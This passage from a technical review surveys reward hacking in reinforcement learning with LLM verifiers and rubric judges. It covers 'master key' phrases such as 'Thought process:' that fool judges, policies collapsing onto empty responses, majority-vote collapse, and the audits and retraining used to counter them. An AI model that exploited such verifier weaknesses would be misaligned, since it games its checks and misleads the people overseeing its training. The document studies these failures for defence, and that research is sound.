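| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more master keys than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which had fairly low false positive rates and agreed well with GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and approve the response because their own answer matches the reference. This would remove most of the benefit of giving the judge a reference.

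They tested this idea by removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Developers cannot always leave the question out, because a judge may need it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

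This result complicates Huang and colleagues' comparison. In their fixed tests, the untrained verifier saw only the two answers, while the fine-tuned verifiers also saw the question. If the training runs used the same prompts, seeing the question may have contributed to the fine-tuned verifier's failure.

Prompting the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts had mixed effects. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

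Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 existing judgments. One was a statement that the problem requires the mode, median and average, without values for any of them. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, almost never accepted a master key, although none of the ten was in its training data. It agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did.

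Most of this robustness seems to have come from the ordinary judgments. Another team had trained Multi-sub RM from the same Qwen2.5-7B model on the original 160,000 judgments, and its rate was already down to 1.1%. Fine-tuning therefore made this model much harder to fool, the opposite of its effect on Huang and colleagues' model. The training data may explain the difference, because the 160,000 judgments were of a base model's responses, which probably included more malformed answers than the polished solutions that Huang and colleagues used.

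Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against Master-RM. Their tests show that it resists known phrases and similar ones, but a policy would sample millions of responses and could find a different kind of response that it wrongly accepts. A verifier that fails such a test will not necessarily fail in training. General-verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the questions from past AIME competitions, yet the policies that Huang and colleagues trained with it improved on every dataset. Huang and colleagues gave their verifiers only the extracted final answer, so an opening phrase elsewhere in the response could not have affected the verdict.

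### The same judge can fail in one run and not in another

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated the same GRPO training with ten random seeds for each condition, using Qwen3-30B as a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty responses. The policies found this exploit through ordinary sampling, without an attacker supplying it.

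The other five runs on MATH did not collapse, although the judge had the same weakness. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe. If a judge causes collapse in half of all runs, even three runs would all look clean 12.5% of the time. Most experiments on language-model verifiers report a single run for each judge.

Li, Wu and Liu then hardened the judge by fine-tuning it on strings that had fooled it. With the hardened judge, none of the 20 runs on MATH and GSM8K collapsed, compared with eight of 20 before. Chance would produce a split this one-sided about three times in a thousand. The mean number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the median fell from 168 to 40. The mean was much higher than the median before hardening because a few runs produced most of the false positives.

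Hardening removed the exploits that these policies found, but others remained. According to Gupta and Joshi, a new search found adversarial strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. A stronger policy or a longer run might discover some of these strings.

### Rubric judges during training

Many medical and scientific questions have no single reference answer, so a judge checks each response against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is one of the few papers to measure how such a judge's errors change during training. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

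Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong if three frontier models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all rejected it. This count is conservative because it leaves out any wrong credit that even one of the three models accepts. The table also shows how often each judge wrongly credited a criterion in a fixed test on the untrained policy's responses.

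| Measurement | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: all criteria wrongly credited, before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Medical: new credits that were wrong, during training | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science: all criteria wrongly credited, before training | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Science: new credits that were wrong, during training | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

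In the medical domain, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same result with GPT-4o-mini. The share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

This share can rise without the judge becoming less accurate. Suppose the policy first gains 60 credits by improving its answers and 40 through the judge's mistakes. If improvement later brings only 20 new credits while mistakes still bring 40, the share due to mistakes rises from 40% to 67%.

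Whatever the cause, training with the weak judge eventually made the policy worse. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the final checkpoint.

The judge also made the same kinds of mistake throughout training, in nearly the same proportions. It credited criteria that the response only partly met, assumed content that the response never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. This pattern fits old mistakes becoming more common better than it fits a judge failing on unfamiliar text. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training as GPT-OSS-120B did. It gave only two to four times as many in the fixed tests, so those tests understated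 the difference between the judges.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar change in medical consultations. It compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a judge from the same family as the training judge, using physicians' criteria that were not part of the training reward. The share of these criteria on which the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward.

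The increase in disagreement is more informative than the disagreement itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant, so it cannot widen the gap between two judges' scores. This holds only if the bias affects all responses equally. A preference for long answers, for example, would have a larger effect as the policy wrote longer ones.

A better judge cannot fix a poor rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores from a single judge rose on the coverage criteria and fell on the physicians' criteria. One answer about a baby's fever was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question. Gupta and Joshi report that even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

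### Verifiers that held up

xVerify-3B produced the most encouraging result for a learned verifier in mathematics. It is a language model fine-tuned to give a verdict without written reasoning, which Huang and colleagues call a discriminative verifier. They used it as the second checker after Math-Verify and compared its rewards with GPT-4o's at seven checkpoints up to step 550. The difference never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow, while the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550. xVerify-3B accepted nonsense answers only 0.4% of the time.

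The small difference from GPT-4o is not conclusive, because master keys also fool GPT-4o, and an exploit that worked on both models would produce no difference. The AIME score is stronger evidence, since a policy that had switched to nonsense answers would not have kept improving at competition problems. But this was one run, and it lasted only about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned generative verifier had failed on the same data.

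Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's robustness: it writes no reasoning that a misleading response could influence, and its training focused on telling right answers from wrong ones. Omitting reasoning cannot be enough, because Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt also asked for only "yes" or "no", and many judges still accepted master keys. The training is the more likely explanation, and it would also fit Multi-sub RM's low false positive rate.

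More accurate verifiers help the policy up to a point. Gupta and Joshi cite runs that used unit tests and language models as verifiers, where the policy's best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier but 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They also cite experiments by Yan and colleagues, who developed VerifyBench, a test for reference-based judges. Judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy, while those at 81% or below left it worse than before training. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge will reward only correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% on VerifyBench in Zhao and colleagues' tests, yet went on to reward "Thought Process:".

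Results for judges that reason at length are harder to interpret. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even with the stronger "gold" judge used to check the results, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. However, they did so partly by writing responses that misled both judges, and the reasoning judge had looked accurate because the gold judge shared its weaknesses.

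It is also unclear how long a judge must withstand training before a developer can trust it. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, who planted eight biases in rubric judges and recorded when policies began to exploit them. Policies exploited six of the eight, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478. They took longer to find biases less closely tied to the task. A 100-step trial would therefore have missed some of the biases that policies later exploited.

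## Can a verifier be trained alongside the policy and stay accurate?

Retraining a verifier during the run, as with an online PRM, requires correctness labels for the policy's new outputs. Verifiers trained on answer keys or human judgments have mostly stayed accurate as the policy changed. Some have improved for a few hundred steps without such labels, but rewards based only on a model's own votes or confidence have collapsed in longer runs.

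### Labels from an answer key

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a method that alternates between training a solver for some training steps and training a verifier. Both are language models. The verifier reads a problem and the solver's solution, judges each step in writing, and gives an overall verdict. A rule checks the solution's final answer against the answer key. The verifier earns 1 if its verdict agrees with the result of that check and 0 if not, plus a bonus for following the required format. Like the PRM in PRIME, it learns to score steps without step labels, but it learns by reinforcement learning and writes out its reasoning.

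The solver's update combines the rule's grade with the verifier's step judgments:

advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage

where α is between 0 and 1. In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if the verifier calls it correct and −1/K if not, so the step rewards can never total more than 1, however many steps the solver writes.

At first the verifier soon collapsed into answering "incorrect" every time, because the untrained solver was mostly wrong. If the solver is right 10% of the time, this answer is right 90% of the time, but the solver can't learn from it. The remedy was to weight each example by one over the square root of the number of examples in its class. With 10% correct solutions, each correct one then counts three times as much as each incorrect one, and the correct solutions make up 25% of the total weight instead of 10%.

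With the repaired verifier, the solver scored on average 25.5% higher in relative terms on five competition-level maths benchmarks than solvers trained on outcome rewards alone. The verifier, trained from a 7-billion-parameter base model, judged steps on the hardest parts of ProcessBench better than a 72-billion-parameter Qwen maths model.

*RL Tango* also argues that sampled verdicts are harder to exploit than fixed scores because they vary at random. This is only partly convincing, because training would still favour a trick that the verifier accepts 70% of the time over an honest attempt that it accepts 40% of the time. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, an unreliable trigger stopped being worth exploiting only because correct answers always earned the reward. The solver's outcome reward, which still comes from the answer key, is probably a stronger protection than the randomness.

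A single model can also serve as both policy and verifier. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes RISE, in which a model solves a batch of problems and then grades some of its own solutions. A rule scores each solution 1 if the boxed answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if there is no box. When grading, the model earns a reward if it predicts this score exactly. Each update uses responses from both tasks, with 1,024 problems to solve and 128 solutions to grade.

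The table compares RISE with ordinary training on the answer check, with results averaged over five maths benchmarks. The last column shows the score a grader would get by calling every solution wrong, assuming all the answers were boxed.

| Qwen2.5 model | Problems solved, ordinary | Problems solved, RISE | Own solutions graded correctly, ordinary | Own solutions graded correctly, RISE | Calling every solution wrong |
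|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

RISE greatly improved grading and slightly improved problem-solving. But the smallest model's grading was no more accurate than rejecting every solution. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 2.9% of the problems and graded 85% of its solutions correctly, while rejecting them all would have been correct about 97% of the time. The larger models learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and their grading was 8 to 12 percentage points more accurate than rejecting everything.

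Liu and colleagues also tested whether the solutions to be graded had to come from the current policy. They replaced them with solutions from the last checkpoint of an ordinary run, mixed into the training data in the same proportion. The model solved problems about as well as before but graded its own solutions much less accurately. The replacement solutions came from a fully trained policy, so they were not out of date in the usual sense. The result suggests that a verifier needs examples from the policy it will judge, rather than from an older or more advanced one.

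RISE did not test whether such a verifier resists exploitation. The model's grades never served as the reward for its solutions, so training did not reward it for fooling its own grading. Liu and colleagues leave to future work the use of these grades as rewards on problems without an answer key.

### Labels from people, for proofs and critiques

An answer key can't be used to check a proof. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training but returned to them in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a verifier trained on human experts' grades. The experts gave each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor faults and 0 for a fatal one. The verifier wrote an analysis and a grade, and its reward was higher the closer its grade was to the experts'.

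Under this reward, the verifier could score well on a flawed proof by giving the right grade, even if the faults it described did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify the grade. Its score became a factor in the verifier's reward, so inventing a fault lowered the reward even when the grade was right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so the improvement may partly reflect its biases.

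DeepSeek then used the verifier to reward a proof-writing model. As this model improved, it produced proofs that were harder for the verifier to grade, and these became new training data. To label them, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to check every analysis that reported a fault. A proof received a low grade if enough analyses agreed on that grade and passed the check, and full marks if the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported faults. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. The labels were then only as reliable as the two models, though both had learned from experts and the procedure used far more computation per proof than a single verdict.

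People can also supply written criticism. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy is itself a judge that reads two responses to a prompt, writes a critique and picks the better response. With only two options, it can often pick correctly for bad reasons. Among the existing judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so for 44%.

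The team therefore added a reward for critiques that make the same main points as a human critique. They had human critiques for only 36,255 of 164,062 comparisons, so they trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for the others. Each training step has this order:

1. The policy writes critiques for a batch of comparisons.
2. GPT-5-mini scores those that have a human critique to match.
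3. MetaRM trains on these scores.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the remaining critiques.
5. The policy trains on all the rewards.

MetaRM learns from the policy's latest critiques before it affects the policy. A frozen version started with similar accuracy but gradually got worse during training, while the updated version remained accurate. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern for PRIME on a very different task.

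The effect on the final judges was smaller. Across seven benchmarks, updating MetaRM instead of keeping it frozen raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 55.5% for a Qwen model and from 62.7% to 63.6% for a Llama model. Updating it with a higher learning rate and two passes over each batch lowered the Qwen model's average to 54.1%, below the result with a frozen MetaRM.

Online updates did not prevent reward hacking either. In extended runs, the policy began to repeat the same critique, and the critique reward rose unreasonably while accuracy in choosing the better response fell. Wang and colleagues saw this both with direct comparison to human critiques and with MetaRM, so the fault probably lay in the scoring that supplied MetaRM's labels. Although the human critiques were a trusted source, the policy could still exploit the model that compared its text with them. Wang and colleagues responded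 by instructing the scoring model to look for repetition first.

### Starting with a few labels

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses answer labels only at the start of training. The model being trained writes solutions to science questions and strategies for checking them, such as repeating a calculation backwards or testing a physical constraint. A separate frozen model with 235 billion parameters applies every strategy to every solution and records a pass or a fail.

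The first stage used 4,000 questions with known answers. A strategy's reward rose with the number of wrong solutions it rejected, but turned negative if it rejected any correct one. The second stage used up to 30,000 questions without answers. A solution's reward was now the share of strategies it passed, and solutions that passed at least 80% of them counted as correct when scoring the strategies.

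Agreement alone was a poor reward in the second stage because the model wrote many similar, superficial strategies, such as format checks, which nearly every solution passes. If every solution passes every check, all of them earn a reward of 1 and the solver learns nothing. To prevent this, He and colleagues converted each strategy into a vector representing its meaning. They rewarded strategies for being close to the group's average, which discourages irrelevant ones, and for lying in different directions from that average, which discourages repetition.

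The table shows Qwen3-8B's results with 18,000 unlabelled questions, as accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and as the average over three science benchmarks.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 43.9% |
| Unlabelled stage only, rewarding agreement | 58.1% | 43.5% |
| Both stages, rewarding agreement | 63.1% | 44.4% |
| Both stages, with the added rewards for strategies | 64.1% | 45.0% |
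| As above, but the policy applies the strategies itself | 59.6% | 42.7% |

Without the labelled start, the model ended up slightly worse than before training. It also got worse when it applied its own strategies, so the outside judge mattered as much as the labels. A large judge was not enough by itself. When the 235-billion-parameter model judged solutions without the strategies, the results were even worse, averaging 42.5%. The gains are small. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the rise from 61.6% to 64.1% means five more correct answers.

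### Learning from the model's own majority

Test-time reinforcement learning uses no correctness labels. The model answers each problem many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifier to this method, using the same weights for the solver and the verifier. To check an answer, the model substitutes it back into the problem and looks for a contradiction.

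How the method uses the verifier depends on the share of 64 sampled responses that give the most common answer:

- At 60% or more, the majority answer becomes the label, and the verifier trains on it as well.
- Below 40%, the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. The most common answer that passes more than half of its checks becomes the label. If none does, training skips the problem.
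- In between, the majority answer becomes the label and the verifier plays no part.

The thresholds are based on the measured accuracy of the labels. Labels chosen by the verifier were up to about 5 points more accurate than majority labels on problems where the responses disagreed widely, but barely more accurate on other problems.

One study trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 maths problems without their answers, and compared a verifier trained alongside the solver with a frozen one. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 0.35 as the solver changed, while the jointly trained verifier's fell to a negligible level. Freezing the verifier also cut the solver's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 18.2% to 9.8%. The jointly trained verifier was still not strict, as its false positive ratio fell only to about 0.6. That figure is hard to reconcile with a negligible error rate unless it refers to the share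 of the remaining errors that were wrong acceptances.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | 2025 AIME | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 31.3% |
| Majority vote | 3.3% | 32.7% |
| Majority vote with joint verifier and length reward | 18.2% | 42.5% |
| Answer key | 22.5% | 45.6% |

The verifier accounts for only part of the improvement in the third row. The full method also rewards correct-looking solutions of unusual length, to keep the policy from writing the same kind of solution every time. On the five benchmarks where Li and colleagues report this comparison, adding the verifier without the length reward raised the average from 35.8% to 37.0%, though scores on two of them fell. Adding the length reward then raised the average to 42.3%.

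The run was also fairly short. One pass over 14,000 problems, with 32 in each batch, takes about 440 steps.

### Self-generated rewards in longer runs

Majority voting often gives surprisingly accurate rewards at first. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times with 15, 15, 4, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 40, and the right answer is 12. The majority answer, 15, is wrong, but the vote correctly rejects the other six responses, so 75% of the rewards are right.

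Training then makes 15 more likely. Once all eight responses give 15, the average reward has risen from 0.25 to 1 and every reward is wrong, although the label hasn't changed. The procedure for assigning rewards is also the same and the votes are always up to date, but the policy's drift has made a mostly accurate reward completely inaccurate.

Real runs show the same decline. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% over about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Li and colleagues found that reward accuracy dropped to around 0.4 with plain majority voting, compared with more than 0.8 for their own method.

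The decline seems to be general. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Bingxiang He and colleagues that tested several rewards computed from the model's own outputs on large training sets. Every reward made the policy more likely to give the answers it already gave most often, and even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. On small sets of problems, the same kind of training can help a great deal. Majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. If the most common answer is usually right, making it more likely improves accuracy, at least until there is no more accuracy to gain this way.

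A policy can become unable to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. Across three models in another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that it couldn't solve before. Its average accuracy still stayed flat or rose, because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often.

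Some methods reward self-certainty, a measure of how confident the model is in the words it writes. In one comparison, a policy began to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer near step 100, while an online scorer, which used the current policy's weights, did not fail during the 150-step run. Updating the scorer therefore helped, but the test ran for only about 50 steps after the frozen scorer failed, and Gupta and Joshi report that online self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. A frozen scorer has fixed weaknesses that the policy can learn to exploit, while an online scorer changes with the policy, so any update that makes the policy more confident in a wrong answer also raises that answer's next reward.

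### Why an up-to-date verifier can still be wrong

Suppose a solver and a verifier learn only from agreement with each other. If the correct answer is 12, both earn full reward whether they agree on 12 or on 15. Updating the verifier more often makes it agree with the solver sooner, but it cannot correct an error they share.

A verifier trained on majority labels can move this way gradually. The solver begins to favour a wrong answer, which reaches the 60% threshold and becomes a training example for the verifier. The verifier learns to accept the reasoning behind it and may then choose similar wrong answers on problems where the solver is unsure. Its measured errors will keep falling if the test labels come from the same votes. The threshold in Li and colleagues' method slows this process because widely shared answers are usually right at first, but it can't detect a mistake that most responses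 share.

More checks don't help much if they tend to fail together. He and colleagues give the variance of the average of M checks as

variance = ε(1 − ε) ÷ M × (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

where ε is each check's error rate and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two checks. With ρ = 0, eight checks count as eight independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the factor in the last bracket is 4.5, so they count as 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8. Even models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one analysis found that a panel of nine frontier judges was worth only about two independent votes. Checks written and applied by a single set of weights are likely to be more correlated still.

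### How much outside checking is enough

A small amount of outside information can restore most of what self-generated rewards lose. One method that Gupta and Joshi describe has the model vote on an answer, then tries to prove the winning answer in Lean. The translation into formal statements was imperfect, but the resulting policies scored almost the same as those trained on an answer key. One of the three models averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the key.

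Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems also prevented collapse, but only when the developers chose which problems to label rather than picking them at random. To see why, suppose the majority is wrong on 30% of problems. Labelling a random fifth of all problems corrects a fifth of these mistakes, leaving 24% of problems with a wrong label. If every label went to a problem where the majority was wrong, only 10% would remain. Real methods can't identify those problems perfectly, so their benefit lies somewhere in between.

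The outside check doesn't need to be very accurate if it only adjusts the vote. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that used external tools and had a precision of 25% to 39%, so most of the responses it accepted were wrong. When the developers used its verdicts to weight the votes, training beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Results got worse when they used the same verdicts to discard responses.

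Methods that stabilise training without outside information have only delayed collapse. They can keep a policy from becoming certain too quickly, but they cannot correct it when most of its answers to a question are wrong.

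## How can staleness be detected and corrected during a run?

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of a run's logs alone can reliably show whether a verifier is accepting wrong responses, even if the logs include every prompt, response and reward and the policy's weights and gradients at each step. Detecting or correcting the problem requires another source of information about correctness, and the methods differ mainly in how much of this information they need.

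### Why the logs are not enough

The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed during training and never rejects a correct response. Suppose the verifier accepts the same responses in two cases, but all of them are correct in the first case and some are wrong in the second. If a run in each case starts from the same weights and uses the same random choices, both policies write the same responses, receive the same rewards and get the same updates at every step until training ends. An alarm that uses only the logs must therefore go off in both cases or in neither, so it catches real hacking exactly as often as it raises a false alarm, no matter how long the run is or how detailed the logs are.

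Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't let a monitor identify them from the logs alone. The logs would be the same if the right and wrong responses were swapped, so a monitor that judges a particular response correctly before the swap would misjudge it afterwards. Automatic correction that uses only the logs has the same problem, because an update that makes wrong responses rarer and right ones more common would do the opposite after the swap.

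A KL penalty is one correction. It can limit how far the probability of a hack moves from its value under the reference policy, to at most √(KL ÷ 2), but it doesn't control whether that probability rises or falls. The limit is 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 100 points and no longer constrains the probability.

A monitor can still work on a particular task if its designer knows something about it. For example, anyone can tell that "Thank you" is not a solution to a maths problem. Sudden jumps in reward, shrinking responses and repeated text are good reasons to read some of the responses. But the wrong programs that passed leaky tests in Zhang's runs looked like honest attempts, so these signs would probably not have exposed them.

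Gupta and Joshi describe a method that supplies this kind of knowledge through pairs of contrasting sentences. Its developers used the pairs to find a direction in the policy's activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts. During training, they reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high along this direction. With this method, Phi-4-mini hacked its evaluator in 24.9% of cases instead of 99.9%, and solved 12.0% of coding problems instead of 1.2%.

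### When hacks crowd out correct responses

Moya and colleagues also work out when hacks, meaning wrongly accepted responses, become a larger share of all accepted responses. Let q be this share. For correct responses (G), hacks (H) and rejected responses (N), let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. This is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that probability fastest. Under exact gradient ascent in very small steps, q grows if and only if

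(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones, and it can be negative. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It increases with q because hacks influence the update more when they make up more of the accepted responses. A rise in q can therefore make a further rise more likely.

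In a small simulated policy, leakage started at −1 and the squared distance in the second term at 4, so q, the share of accepted responses that were hacks, would grow at first only if it started above 25%. When q started at 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Correctness can rise while q is growing if the policy's acceptance rate rises fast enough to compensate.

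Rejected responses also affect the outcome, although they earn no reward. The team kept the starting share of hacks at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. With leakage at −3, correctness rose throughout, but with leakage at +1 it soon began to fall. Verifiers with the same starting error rate can therefore be harmless or harmful. But a developer cannot use the condition as an alarm, because calculating it requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

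### Auditing a sample of accepted responses

An audit establishes whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate h, the gradient of the probability of a hack, and then update the policy in the opposite direction. If they audit a quarter of the accepted responses at random, they count each hack they find four times to account for hacks among the responses they didn't audit.

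Pushing against hacks can also make correct responses less likely, because the same weights produce both. The team therefore removes the part of h that lies along g, the gradient of the probability of acceptance:

correction direction = h − (g · h ÷ ‖g‖²) × g

A small step against this direction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Since the verifier accepts every correct response, any probability that hacks lose must go to correct responses.

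They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. Each run then had 20 rounds and 320 responses. The table gives averages over five runs.

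| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO pushing directly against h, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO pushing directly against h, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Ordinary GRPO had almost the same acceptance rate as the version with a quarter of responses audited, although its policy was nearly always wrong and the audited version's was nearly always right. Auditing a quarter of responses took 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Removing the part of h along g made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with this step and 65.6% without it.

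This was an easy case for auditing because a program supplied perfect labels, the model could already solve the task, and one obvious hack made up more than half of accepted responses from the start. A rare hack would seldom appear among the audited responses, and the few examples that did would carry large weights and make the correction noisy. The guarantee also fails if the verifier rejects correct responses, because the policy might then stop producing correct responses that the verifier had been rejecting.

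### How much outside checking is enough?

Noticing a problem takes far fewer audits than correcting it. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong response. If 1% are wrong, the sample must be about 300 for the same chance. A developer could audit a few hundred responses at regular intervals and increase the number when errors appear. It would also make sense to audit more responses to problems that the policy rarely solves, since hacks can make up most of the accepted responses there.

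Egashira and colleagues tested how much correction a faulty checker needs by replacing it with a perfect one on some training steps. They used the arithmetic task in which planted errors had led to plateaus and collapses. With the perfect checker on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, and runs that would have collapsed did so more slowly. Preventing collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. At 256 responses per step, a 500-step run needs 12,800 trusted verdicts at the lower rate and 64,000 at the higher one.

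In most of these runs, the policy still learned to exploit the faulty checker, whose false positive rate rose to 1. The policy learned to write the trigger and also solve the problem. Once every response contains the trigger, all further learning comes from the perfect checker. The faulty checker remains as stale as before, even though the policy's answers are mostly right.

With the perfect checker, a correct response earns the same reward with or without the trigger, so the reward does not train the policy to drop it. Moya and colleagues' correction discourages hacks directly, but copying the hint in their experiments always produces a wrong answer. Nobody appears to have tested the correction on a trigger that can appear in a correct response.

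When a checker rejects correct answers, a developer can estimate how often it does so and adjust for it during the run. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small second verifier, then uses the results to estimate the false negative rate and correct the policy's update. With planted errors that depended on the answer's format, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary rule-based checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the answer key contained the same mistakes that the policy tended to make.

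### Refitting a reward model to old labels

A developer can retrain a learned reward model, even without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues call the original fit inconsistent under a later policy, since even unlimited data from the starting one would not correct it. Their method keeps the old preference pairs but gives each a weight:

weight = (probability of both responses under the current policy) ÷ (their probability under the starting policy)

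The probability of a pair of responses is the product of their individual probabilities, so if the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the first response and twice as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of six in the reward model's training loss. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs then equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. The old labels remain usable because people's preference between two texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

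Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be ideal but would take too much computation, so the team retrained it after every 100,000 responses. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy rather than the starting one. The table shows how often a larger "gold" reward model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
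|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Much of this gain may not come from the reweighting. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Changing the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%. The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate training, so the team raised each weight to the power of 0.001. This turns 1,000 into 1.007 and one in a million into 0.986, so most pairs counted almost equally.

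More frequent retraining gave worse results. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because they reset the value model each time, and it took a while to become accurate again. GRPO has no value model, so it might allow more frequent retraining.

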